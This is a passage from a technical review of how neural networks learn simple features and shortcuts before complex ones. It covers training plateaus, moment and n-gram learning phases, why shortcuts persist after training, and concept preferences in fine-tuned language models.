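One variant of the task is evidence against a strict order in which interactions between fewer features are always learned first. Each string had five groups of four answers, with one selector for the group and another for the answer within it. Using one selector means combining two features, and using both means combining three, so under a strict order the loss would level off again after the model learned to use one selector. Instead, it fell directly from log 20 to almost zero.

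### Leaving the plateau

On the plateau, the gradient is small because the K answers to each string pull the network's output in different directions and nearly cancel. For K = 20, Sahasrabudhe measured the curvature of the loss there as about +2.8 in the steepest direction and −0.005 in the most negative one. The negative value means that the plateau lies near a saddle point, and the loss curves about 560 times less along the way out than in the steepest direction. Successive weight changes pointed in almost unrelated directions during the plateau, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 (identical directions would score 1). At the drop, the similarity rose to about 0.8.

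The network made some progress before the loss showed it. On average, swapping selectors began to affect the loss about halfway through the wait. This resembles the hidden progress that Barak and colleagues found with parities.

A two-layer linear network's loss was still at log K after 30,000 steps. Such a network scores each output character by adding separate contributions from the string and the selector. The correct character for a given selector depends on the string, so no fixed contribution from the selector can work. Recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, did leave the plateau. The comparison shows that a network must be nonlinear to leave it, but doesn't explain why nonlinear networks take so long to do so.

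Higher learning rates, which make training noisier, kept the network on the plateau longer. Raising the rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the wait 3.6-fold, from 2,100 steps to 7,550. With small, noiseless steps, the higher rate would have shortened it to about 315. At a rate of 0.005, the network did not learn to use the selector at all. These results suggest that the plateau is not a dip with a barrier around it, because noise in the gradient should help the network get out of one.

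Smaller batches also make the gradient noisier. The table gives the wait for K = 20.

| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

Small batches take more steps mostly because each step uses fewer examples. The smallest batch still needed 1.8 times as many examples as a batch of 128, but the evidence for an effect of batch size comes almost entirely from that one row. The other four batch sizes differ by at most 25% in the examples they needed, and the largest batch, which has the least noise, needed more than the next two largest.

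Sahasrabudhe suggests that noise mostly pushes the weights along steep directions, which makes it harder for them to align with the flat direction of escape. This remains a conjecture because the experiments did not measure the direction of the noise. It also fits poorly with the earlier finding that small batches and high learning rates make networks rely less on shortcuts, although the tasks differ. A shortcut produces large errors on minority examples, whereas the marginal prediction in the selector task is equally uncertain about every example.

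The main weakness of the study is that most results come from a single random seed. Where Sahasrabudhe used three seeds, the standard deviation of the wait ranged from 22% to 71% of its mean, so a 1.8-fold effect in single runs is weak evidence. The learning rate's effect is better supported. With K = 20 and three seeds, the mean wait rose from 5,750 steps at a rate of 0.002 to 30,300 at 0.003. But with K = 5, there was no clear trend between 0.005 and 0.01.

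### Means before covariances in images

Researchers grade the structure of photographs by statistical *moments*, because photographs have no selector. The mean of a class is its average image. The covariance describes how pairs of pixel values vary together, and higher moments involve three or more values at once.

The three-bit example fits on the same scale. Its two classes differ in the mean of x₃, which is 0.8 when y = +1 and −0.8 when y = −1. The means of x₁ and x₂ are zero in both classes, but their covariance is −1 in one class and +1 in the other. When the label is a parity of k bits, the classes first differ in the k-th moment.

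*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that networks begin training as nearly linear classifiers, but left open why. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, studied which statistics of the data a network uses. They made artificial versions of CIFAR-10, trained a ResNet-18 on each version and tested it on the real photographs. They compared its accuracy with that of a ResNet-18 trained on the real photographs from the same starting weights.

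| Artificial training images | What they share with the real images | Steps for which test accuracy matched |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from a bell curve for each class | mean and covariance | about 50 |
| Images from a simple generative network | mean, covariance and some higher-order structure | about 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | more of the higher-order structure | about 2,000 |

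The classes of bell-curve images differ only in their means and covariances. If a model trained on them for 50 steps is as accurate as one trained for as long on photographs, the other structure in the photographs has not yet improved accuracy. The two models may still make different predictions on individual images.

The same pattern appeared in a vision transformer, several convolutional networks, and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The weights of the pretrained network are far from random, which rules out the simple explanation that a network responds mainly to means and covariances because it adds up many pixels with random signs.

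The later stages are harder to interpret than the first. A data set can match a chosen mean and covariance and have no higher-order structure, but no distribution has structure up to the third moment, or any later one, and none beyond it. The images from the two generative models therefore differ in how realistic they are, but they do not isolate the effect of particular moments. The study also covers only one set of photographs.

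The order of moments is a property of the data that a network uses, and it can rise without the network's function becoming more complex. Refinetti and colleagues demonstrated this with a single unit that always computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so its decision boundary is always a straight line. They trained it to separate points in two rectangles, one for each class. The line first followed the difference between the class means, then turned to account for the covariance, and finally turned again in response to fourth-order statistics. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, caution that neither this tendency to use lower-order moments first nor spectral bias is simply a generalisation of the other.

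### What the U-shaped curves show

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues reversed the earlier test by training networks on real images and testing them throughout training on artificial ones. This shows which statistics an ordinary network responds to, rather than which would be enough to train one.

In one experiment, researchers altered the photographs of one class to have the mean and covariance of another, while changing the pixels as little as possible. For example, they gave photographs of aeroplanes the statistics of photographs of trucks. After about 1,000 training steps, a convolutional network assigned more than 40% of the altered images to the class whose statistics they had been given. Guessing would assign 10% to that class, and a network that still recognised the original objects would assign far fewer.

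They also generated images that matched a few statistics of a class and were otherwise as random as possible. For CIFAR-10, these images look nothing like the objects they represent, but networks classified many of them correctly early in training. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images that matched only the distribution of each pixel than on images that also matched the covariances. On some data sets, networks briefly did better on images with independent pixels than on real ones.

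Accuracy on the artificial images later fell, often to below 10%, so the loss on these images was U-shaped over training. The loss rose because the networks had come to depend on structure that the artificial images lacked. They may still have been using means and covariances, since a network that used both kinds of information would also make mistakes when one was missing. The loss hardly rose for handwritten digits, probably because means and covariances are enough to produce recognisable digits.

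Belrose and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They write the average loss as a sum with one group of terms for each order of moment. The terms of order n are divided by n factorial, so the low-order terms dominate if the network's function is reasonably smooth at the start of training. Training can then increase the higher-order terms. This makes the order plausible but does not prove that the terms must become important one after another.

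### From single words to longer sequences

Language models predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. A *unigram* model assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, regardless of context. A *bigram* model uses only the previous token, and an n-gram model uses the previous n − 1. Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies are moments of the data if each token is coded as a list of zeros with a single 1, so moments of increasing order correspond to n-grams of increasing length.

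The loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly, with no plateau like the one in the selector task. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found plateaus by following individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights. The loss on a given token in a given text typically stayed high, dropped within a limited period and then levelled off. These drops came at different times for different tokens, so the overall loss fell smoothly. The loss on the same token dropped at similar times in runs with different random seeds, and it tended to drop later for tokens that depend on longer contexts. A sudden drop is compatible with an escape from a saddle point, but the researchers did not measure curvature.

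In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared language models with n-gram models throughout training. They used 1,418 saved models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Most were Transformers, and the rest were Mamba and RWKV models, which process text without the Transformer's attention mechanism. They correlated each saved model's log-probabilities for about 78,000 words in context with those from n-gram counts.

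The correlation with unigrams peaked first, then the correlation with bigrams, and so on up to five-grams. As the models' correlation with longer n-grams rose, their correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

Bigram and unigram predictions overlap, which can inflate each correlation. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, a word's log-probability given the previous word is its overall log-probability plus a term for the association between the two words. The predictions of a model that has learned only word frequencies will therefore also correlate with bigram predictions. But the overlap would not by itself make the correlations peak one after another.

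Michaelov and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by fitting three predictors together: unigram probability, five-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context. The unigram weight rose first, while the five-gram weight stayed at or slightly below zero. The five-gram weight then rose as the unigram weight fell. At the peak of the unigram phase, the three predictors explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. After the earliest steps, they always explained at least half.

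Similarity in meaning is a context-level correlation, because a word such as "harbour" is more likely in a text about ships whatever the exact sentence. Its influence on the models' predictions grew alongside that of unigrams, before the five-gram phase, and persisted through training. Part of the unigram influence also persisted, so even late in training the models gave common words more probability than five-gram counts alone would predict.

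Belrose and colleagues tested the order without using correlations. They generated text from unigram and bigram models and measured the loss on it of Pythia models, a family of open language models with public copies from many stages of training. The loss on unigram text reached its first low point before the loss on bigram text did. Both low points came between about steps 64 and 256, and both losses then rose until around step 1,000, as in the image experiments.

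After that, the losses fell again, which did not happen with images. This was probably due to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from earlier parts of the same text. In the largest model, predictions improved as a generated sequence went on, but only later in training. A low loss on simple text late in training therefore does not show that a model has returned to a simple rule.

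### Interactions between words

A longer context does not always mean a higher-order interaction, because a model could look at four earlier words and add up a contribution from each, which is a rule of order one. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, measured interaction order itself.

They designed a simplified Transformer whose number of layers limits the interactions it can represent. With two, four and six layers, it can represent interactions among at most 3, 9 and 33 tokens. Those numbers include the token being predicted, so the orders as defined here are 2, 8 and 32. They trained these models on a collection of simple short stories and used them to generate artificial versions of the stories. They then trained an ordinary Transformer to fill in missing words in the real stories, and tested it on each artificial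 version during training.

The losses on the different versions were almost the same for about the first 6,000 steps. The loss changed little after 10,000 steps on the order-2 version and levelled off at about 30,000 on the order-8 version. It was still falling at 100,000 on the order-32 version. A small model that predicts the next word showed the same pattern over a shorter time.

On artificial data built only from four-token interactions, the loss plateaued at the level of the best two-token approximation and then at that of the best three-token one. On the real stories, the curves separated only gradually.

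This comes closer than the other language studies to testing the order claim as defined at the start, but the sentences in the artificial stories are often garbled. The stories also come from different generators, so they may differ in more than the order of their interactions. Rende and colleagues note that their sampling method may also leave unwanted correlations in the text.

### A bigram predictor inside the trained model

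The n-gram phases describe a model's output, but they don't show what happens inside the model when its output moves on from bigrams. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched Pythia and GPT-2 models for small sets of weights that can make bigram predictions on their own. They froze each model's weights and trained a mask that keeps some of them and sets the others to zero. They did not mask the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back.

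Every model contained a subnetwork whose token-by-token losses had a correlation above 0.95 with those of a true bigram model. About 10 million weights were enough for the best match, however large the full model was. In the Pythia model with a billion weights, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside those tables reached 0.96. Most of the selected weights were in the first layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token position separately.

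The subnetwork matched the bigram model best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's output had been closest to bigrams. Training apparently kept improving the bigram predictor while other parts of the model increasingly shaped the output. The predictor was still there at the end of training but was less compact, as the best correlation with 500,000 weights had fallen from 0.949 to 0.919.

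Removing the subnetwork made the full model produce a single common token over and over, while removing the same number of random weights from the same layers had almost no effect. Later abilities therefore seem to build on the bigram predictor rather than replace it. However, the search also finds bigram subnetworks in untrained models, though these match bigram predictions less closely. Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training, so finding a subnetwork is weaker evidence than the effect of removing it.

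*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) suggests that an early bigram phase can also leave lasting errors. In a large collection of English text, the bigram count for the ungrammatical sentence "Patrick is about to talk to" is 649 times higher than for the grammatical "Patrick is irritating to talk to". The hypothesis is that a model that learns such misleading counts during its bigram phase may keep preferring the wrong sentence.

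### Broad grammatical categories first

The same work treats the n-gram sequence as an approximation, because networks also learn categories of words early and use them where n-gram counts are sparse. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) studied how such categories form by training 100 very small Transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, on an artificial language.

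Its sentences contain words from four 40-word categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. N, P and Q each split into two halves, and a word from one half of N must go with words from the matching halves of P and Q. The halves of P and Q split again into quarters that must match, so only 10 of the 40 Q words are allowed after a given word from P.

The models first learned that a Q word comes next, then which half of Q it belongs to, and finally which quarter. At step 15,000, the 40 most probable words in one example were exactly the 40 words of Q, but words from the allowed and forbidden quarters were mixed together. The model's grammar was too general, and it ranked some combinations that never occurred in training above others that did.

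The researchers' main graph makes the order look slightly more certain than it is. It plots the total probability given to the correct category, half and quarter. A quarter is part of a half, and a half is part of a category, so the curves have to appear in that order even for an untrained model. The mixed ranking at step 15,000 is better evidence. So is the internal coding of the words in a separate model, which separated into categories by step 24,000, halves by 69,000 and quarters by 134,000. The order also held when the researchers rearranged the categories M, N and P.

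Interaction order does not explain this sequence. The word from P alone determines the correct quarter of Q, so all three levels of the grammar have order one. A likelier explanation is that the broad distinctions affect more of each sentence. The main category matters at every position, the halves matter for predicting both P and Q, and the quarters matter only for Q. If so, the early over-general grammar resembles the temporary "a salmon can fly" error that Saxe and colleagues described. These models represented each word with only four numbers, so the timing may be quite different in larger models.

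### Architecture, starting weights and data

The language results make it unlikely that the order comes from one architecture. Michaelov and colleagues trained a Transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same text in the same sequence. From step 80 onwards, the three models' log-probabilities had correlations of at least 0.93. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the main cause of the phases. But all three models also used gradient-based training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the task from that of the training method. The Mamba and RWKV models were small, with at most 169 million weights.

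The starting weights also don't fully explain the order. The pretrained image network learned in the same order as networks that started untrained. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found a single direction in language models' internal activity that encodes word frequencies. This direction was absent from untrained Pythia models and appeared within a few thousand training steps.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) scored facts by how strongly unigram, bigram and trigram counts in the training text favoured the right answer. These scores, calculated before training, partly predicted when three Pythia models would learn each fact. In the two smaller models, the best prediction relied increasingly on bigrams and trigrams as training continued.

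In ordinary text, however, simple patterns are also frequent, because a word occurs at least as often as any longer sequence that contains it. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may merely favour frequent patterns. Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, since the XOR rule in the three-bit example holds more often than the shortcut the network learns first. None of these studies of photographs and natural text varied the number of inputs in an interaction while holding its frequency constant, so they don't show how much of the learning order comes from gradient descent and how much from the data.

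## Why the shortcut often remains after training

A network that learns a shortcut first does not necessarily keep it. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the weights on x₃ shrank once the network began to learn the XOR rule. Whether a shortcut remains depends on whether using it still lowers the loss on the training data, and several explanations for why shortcuts persist do not involve the order of learning.

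### Images with two halves

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether shortcuts persist, using images that each joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired the digit 0 with cars and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks, so either half of the image determined the label. GoogLeNet, an image network, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

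To find out which half of the image a trained network used, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image chosen at random. When they replaced the digit, all four networks they tested did no better than chance. When they replaced the photograph, the outputs hardly changed, and the networks were as confident when the photograph contradicted the digit as when it agreed.

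The digit always predicted the class correctly in these images, so training never penalised the networks for relying on it. A second experiment did penalise relying on the simple feature, which separated the classes with a single threshold but was right only 95% of the time. Every other feature was always right, but its values fell into seven bands that alternated between the classes. Networks with one or two hidden layers scored about 95% on new data, but about 50% when the simple feature was random. The same networks learned the bands perfectly when the simple feature was absent, but a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not help when it was present.

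These networks classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples correctly, more than the simple feature alone allows. They must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new data, probably by memorising them. Memorised examples have large margins, so gradient starvation would then leave little gradient for learning the bands.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found a way to make a network learn the photographs. He trained a small fully connected network on the digit-and-photograph images and decomposed each weight matrix into singular components. He then trained another network from scratch with the three strongest input directions of each matrix blocked, and repeated the process, blocking three more each time. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer detected digits.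 In the early rounds, exchanging the digits of the two classes made nearly every answer wrong, and exchanging the photographs made no difference. In later rounds, exchanging the photographs caused errors on more than 70% of images.

The photographs were not hidden in the first network's strongest components. A new network learned them after the digits had become hard to use, which resembles the earlier finding that networks learn complex features when the simple one is absent. The method adds a way to identify the dominant feature from the weights, without anyone having to specify the shortcut. However, error on ordinary test images rose as the digits became unusable. With larger networks trained on ImageNet, the method did about as well as combining networks with different random starting weights (30.4% accuracy against 29.8% on a new task). Muon, an optimiser that gives weaker directions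 relatively larger updates, did not lead the small network to use the photographs either.

### Why a larger margin can favour the shortcut

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the logistic loss by making the network's outputs larger. In a linear classifier, the weights keep growing, and their direction slowly approaches the one with the largest minimum margin for weights of a given length. Two rules that make no training errors can have very different minimum margins.

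Puli, Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to shortcuts in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023). They consider *perception tasks*, in which the core feature determines the label in all the training data and the shortcut adds no information, so a model could bring the loss to zero with the core feature alone. They show that in a linear version of such a task, maximising the margin still leads the model to depend more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

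For example, suppose that there are 100 training images. The background input is +3 or −3, the bird input is +1 or −1, and the two have opposite signs in five images. Each image also has an irrelevant detail, with a value of 10, that appears in no other image. The table shows what each input contributes to the margin in the linear classifier with the largest minimum margin, scaled so that this minimum is 1.

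| Input | Majority image in training | Minority image in training | New minority image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Background | 0.64 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Unique detail | 0.15 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Total (before rounding) | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.42 |

The classifier gets every training image right but every new minority image wrong. A rule that uses only the bird would also make no training errors, but it needs a weight of 1 to reach the same margin, whereas this classifier's weights have a total length of 0.46. The background is a large input, so a small weight on it raises the margin of 95 images, and memorising the five exceptions takes little extra weight. If the unique details had a value of 3 instead of 10, memorising would take more weight. The bird would then contribute 0.69 and the background 0.28, so the classifier would get new minority images right.

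Puli and colleagues find the same preference in models that have no more weights than they need to fit the data, so memorising is not the only cause. To counter it, they propose loss functions that encourage equal margins instead of the largest ones. In their linear task, equal margins guarantee that the model depends only on the core feature, and these losses also reduced shortcut learning in several image and language tasks. Equal training margins would not help in the example above, because every training image there already has a margin of exactly 1. The guarantee must therefore rely on data whose exceptions the model cannot memorise one by one.

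Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extend the margin argument to nonlinear networks. They consider data where one input separates the classes with a single threshold and a wide gap, while the other inputs need more complicated boundaries. Under some technical conditions, if training a very wide ReLU network with the logistic loss converges, it converges to the network with the largest margin. They prove that this network, which is equivalent to one with two hidden units, uses only the single-threshold input, however many others there are.

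This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' argument that their networks learned a smaller margin than they could have, because the two papers define margin differently. Shah and colleagues measure how far an input must move before the prediction changes, and a network that combined all the features would have a larger margin by this measure. Morwani and colleagues measure the output relative to the size of the weights, and by that measure a network can get the largest margin by using only the simple input.

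It is less clear how much the margin matters over a normal training run. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that even a single layer trained on fixed features approached the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly. Most networks may therefore never reach the end point that the theory describes. The paper also found that the smallest margin on the training data was a poor guide to accuracy on the different groups.

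### Variation within groups

Squared error does not reward ever-larger margins, because it penalises outputs that overshoot the target. Lim and colleagues show that a shortcut can still dominate a network trained with it. They use the clusters described earlier, with shares πₖ, centres μₖ and variances σₖ². If the centres are at right angles to one another, a fully trained linear network gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

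wₖ = πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (Σᵢ πᵢσᵢ² + πₖ‖μₖ‖²).

The sign of the weight depends on the cluster's label. When all centres have length 1 and all clusters have the same variance σ², the formula reduces to πₖ/(σ² + πₖ). The table shows its value for one cluster with 90% of the data and another with 10%.

| Variance within clusters | Weight for the 90% cluster | Weight for the 10% cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
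| 1 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 0.001 | nearly 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The weights differ because the clusters differ in size. Raising a cluster's weight towards 1 brings the output for that cluster closer to its target, which helps only that cluster's share of the images. It also amplifies random variation along that direction in every image, which adds error. For the smaller cluster, the benefit is nine times smaller but the added error is the same, so the best weight is lower. Without the variation, both weights can reach 1.

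When the variance is 1, the clusters overlap too much for any rule to separate them, so part of the preference for the larger cluster is statistically justified. But the larger cluster still gets almost twice the weight when the variance is 0.1 and the clusters overlap very little.

This explanation does not depend on gradient descent. The formula gives the best linear function for the data, so any method that fully minimises the squared error will find it, whichever feature it fits first. More data from the same source would not change the weights.

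A feature that is learned faster can end with a smaller weight. A stronger signal, meaning a longer μₖ, gives a larger eigenvalue and faster learning. But less weight is then needed to reach the target, so the final weight is smaller unless the variance is large. Lim and colleagues accept that this limits how well eigenvalues can predict which feature will dominate a trained network.

They also examined a penalty on large outputs, one of the remedies for the margin problem. They proved that as this penalty grows, the relative weights of a linear network trained with logistic loss approach those it would have under squared error. A strong penalty therefore replaces the preference for large margins with the dependence on cluster size and variance. When they trained a small ReLU network to separate four clusters in a plane, its decision boundary shifted in the same way.

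### When several cues are equally good

Hermann and colleagues gave networks two features that each predicted the class correctly 90% of the time. The networks relied more on the feature that was easier to extract, or more "available". In one version, each image contained a coloured circle and a coloured square, and both colours indicated the class. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, and if that shape was large enough, it could do so even when the shape's colour predicted the class less reliably. Size alone may therefore explain part of networks' reliance on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does. Adding layers to fully connected networks strengthened their preference for the more available feature.

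Hermann and colleagues also prove that very wide linear networks have no such preference. This is consistent with the cluster formula, because they assume that the variation within each class is small, and the formula also gives nearly equal weights in that case.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on images of simple figures whose colour, size, shape and orientation each indicated which of three classes the image belonged to. On test images where the cues disagreed, a fully connected network and a vision transformer classified by colour almost every time. A residual network also relied most on colour but made some use of the other cues. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied most on size. In the same experiment with photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age.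 None of these three cues fully accounted for the networks' answers, so the networks probably used another cue that the researchers had not labelled.

They then looked for the smallest residual network that could learn each cue on its own. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 weights were not enough for orientation. The residual network had preferred the cues in the same order. The number of weights needed is only a rough measure of a cue's complexity, because a small network may fail to learn a cue that its weights could in principle express.

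Scimeca and colleagues attribute the shortcut's persistence to the number of solutions that rely on it. They took networks that relied on one cue, disturbed their weights at random, and retrained them on images where all the cues agreed. Networks that relied on colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while networks that relied on another cue increasingly switched to colour as the disturbance grew. They also connected a colour-based solution to an orientation-based one by a path of weight settings with almost no training loss, and most of the networks along that path relied on colour. Switching a colour-based network to orientation would therefore not have reduced the training loss, since both fitted the data equally well.

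### How much data the network has

More data can remove a shortcut or introduce a new one. Marty and colleagues use their description-length theory to predict which will happen. As in the three-bit example, a more accurate core rule replaces a simpler shortcut once there are enough examples for its total savings to exceed the extra bits needed to state it. But suppose the core rule is right 90% of the time, and a complex cue specific to the training data, such as the marks left by particular hospital scanners, would raise accuracy to 99%. Using the marks saves about 0.39 bits per example. If describing them takes 2,000 extra bits, the savings exceed this beyond about 5,150 examples. With a larger data set, the network would use the marks and become less reliable in a new hospital. The network can rely mainly on the core rule when the data set is large enough to favor that rule over the simpler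 shortcut but too small to favor using the marks.

Marty and colleagues tested both predictions with networks that decided whether a handwritten digit was small or large. The simple shortcut was the digit's colour. The complex cue was a pattern in the last column of pixels, drawn from a bank of arbitrary patterns that the network had to memorise. They trained new networks on data sets of different sizes and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each feature among the test images. As the data sets grew, the networks shifted from relying on colour to relying on shape in one set-up, and from shape to the patterns in the other. The first shift happened at a smaller data set size when colour was less reliable, and the second at a larger size when the bank held more patterns. Across all conditions, the predicted and observed sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of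 0.976. The switch was gradual, however, and networks near the switching point used both features.

The theory explains less than this correlation suggests. The researchers estimated the bits needed for each rule by training networks on one feature at a time and adding up the extra loss before the networks learned the rule. A rule therefore counts as short if these networks learn it from few examples. The theory predicts how two features will compete from how easily networks learn each one alone, but it does not explain why one of them is easier to learn.

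The theory also describes an ideal learner, which gradient descent may not match. In the experiment with seven bands, the simple feature gave no information about a tenth of the examples, and a learner could identify those examples from the feature's value. Using the bands would therefore save about 0.1 bits per example on average, so the theory predicts a switch to them with enough data. The networks had enough examples to learn the bands alone but did not switch. Either switching required more examples, or training failed to find the better solution.

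### Retraining the last layer

A network may rely on a shortcut because it never learned the core feature, or because it learned the feature but gives it too little weight. *Last-layer retraining* helps tell these cases apart. Researchers keep the earlier layers of a trained network and fit a new output layer on unseen data, often with equal numbers of images from each group. This can work only if the earlier layers already compute the core feature.

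Training a new output layer is not enough to remove the shortcut. In two image tasks and two text tasks, Hill and colleagues found no improvement over ordinary training when the data for the new layer had the same balance of groups as the original training data, and large improvements when the balance was better. Earlier work, however, had reported improvements even when the new data came from the same unbalanced source as the training set. Some methods improve the balance indirectly, without using group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, gives more weight to examples for which the original network assigned the correct answer a low probability.

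In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to the damage done by a shortcut. They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks, the last of which was the output layer. For each task they made two versions of the data, one in which the shortcut was uninformative and one in which it matched the label in 127 of every 128 images. They trained some blocks on one version and the rest on the other, in parallel, so that neighbouring blocks could adapt to each other. The table shows how much error the shortcut added on test images where it was uninformative. Each range covers the four networks, all pretrained on ImageNet.

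| Task and shortcut | Extra error that a clean output layer removes | Extra error from a biased output layer on clean features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with digit watermarks | 76–81% | about 0% |
| Waterbirds with backgrounds | 67–80% | 0–1% |
| CelebA hair colour with gender | 67–88% | 0–18% |

For Waterbirds, ResNet-18 had an error rate of 2.1% after training on the clean data and 18.2% after training on the biased data. When the earlier blocks were trained on the biased data and the output layer on the clean data, the rate was about 7.5%, so the earlier blocks had kept most but not all of the information about the birds.

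The last column shows that the problem begins before the output layer. Training only that layer on biased data did little harm in most cases, because the clean features below it carried little information about the shortcut. The earlier blocks learn to represent the shortcut, and the later ones, especially the output layer, then give too little weight to the core feature. Networks represented the watermarks mostly in the middle blocks, and gender mostly in the block just before the output layer.

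Pretraining probably accounts for some of this success, since a network that already recognises objects starts with useful features for birds and faces. Yunis trained his network from scratch on digits and photographs, without this advantage. He combined the middle layers of five networks from the early rounds and trained a linear classifier on them to tell cars from trucks. It was right only 65% of the time, so a new output layer would have had few useful features to draw on. For networks from the later rounds, the figure was 69%, but the uncertainty was about as large as the difference.

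In the three-bit example, retraining the output layer on balanced data would help little if training stopped while the network used only x₃ and the XOR combinations had hardly grown. If training stopped after some hidden units had learned XOR, retraining could give those units more weight and reduce the weight on x₃.

### Finding the minority group from early mistakes

*Just Train Twice*, a method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, briefly trains a network and records which training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second network, counting those examples several times. If the first network has learned only the shortcut, the examples it gets wrong are the minority group, and giving them more weight weakens the correlation. The method therefore depends on the network learning the shortcut first, unlike last-layer retraining, which uses what the network has learned by the end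 of training.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this order in a simplified model with separate subnetworks for the two features. The network initially learns the shortcut faster if

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ,

where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. The factor 2α − 1 is the average product of the shortcut and the label, which was 0.8 for x₃. When α is 95%, the shortcut has to be only 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. When α is 70%, it has to be 2.5 times as strong.

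Even when a shortcut dominates the finished network, the early mistakes may not identify the minority group. Waterbirds are the rarer class in the Waterbirds data set, so a network might begin by calling every bird a landbird. It would then misclassify all of the roughly 1,100 waterbirds in the training set. Only 56 of these are shown on land, so Just Train Twice would mostly increase the weight of images that agree with the shortcut. The staircase tasks of Qiu and colleagues cause a different problem, because a network that learns parts of both rules at once makes mistakes that don't depend only on the shortcut.

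Even when the network learns the shortcut first, the first stage can run too long. The network may then memorise the minority examples, as the Waterbirds network did when it reached perfect training accuracy, and leave no mistakes to identify them by. No stopping time would work for the images that joined digits to photographs, because the digit predicted the correct label in every training image and there was no minority group to find.

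## Shortcuts in fine-tuned language models

What a network learned earlier can affect which feature it learns easily, as with the networks that classified cats and dogs. Language models have a much longer training history. Developers first train them to predict text from a very large collection (*pretraining*), then train them on a much smaller data set for a particular purpose (*fine-tuning*).

### Concepts the model already has

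An untrained network would have to combine many letters to tell Spanish from English, and many words to recognise a medical question. A pretrained model already computes such distinctions in its *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes a text, and a weighted sum of them can often pick out the Spanish passages or the medical questions. With activations as the features, these rules have order one, however many words they depend on. Simplicity therefore depends on the model's earlier training, because a concept is simple for the model if a small change to the existing weights is enough to use it.

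In 2026, researchers tested which of two concepts a model uses when both fit the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to give one label to Spanish passages containing code and another to English prose. The intended task was to tell code from prose, but language predicted the label equally well. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the fine-tuned model assigned labels by language.

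The researchers repeated the test with 37 features, including capital letters, emotional tone and lying. These gave 663 usable pairs, each with two ways of matching up the features. They scored each contest on passages where the two features disagreed, using the average log-odds with which the model followed one feature rather than the other. They then gave every feature a single number, its *feature strength*, chosen so that

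result of A against B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

Each feature has a strength, much as a chess player has a rating. Strengths fitted without a given pair of features correctly predicted the winner of that pair in 92.4% of cases. The strongest features included the language of a passage and the replacement of letters with digits, both of which show throughout the text. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest, although harmful advice did better in a model with 27 billion weights.

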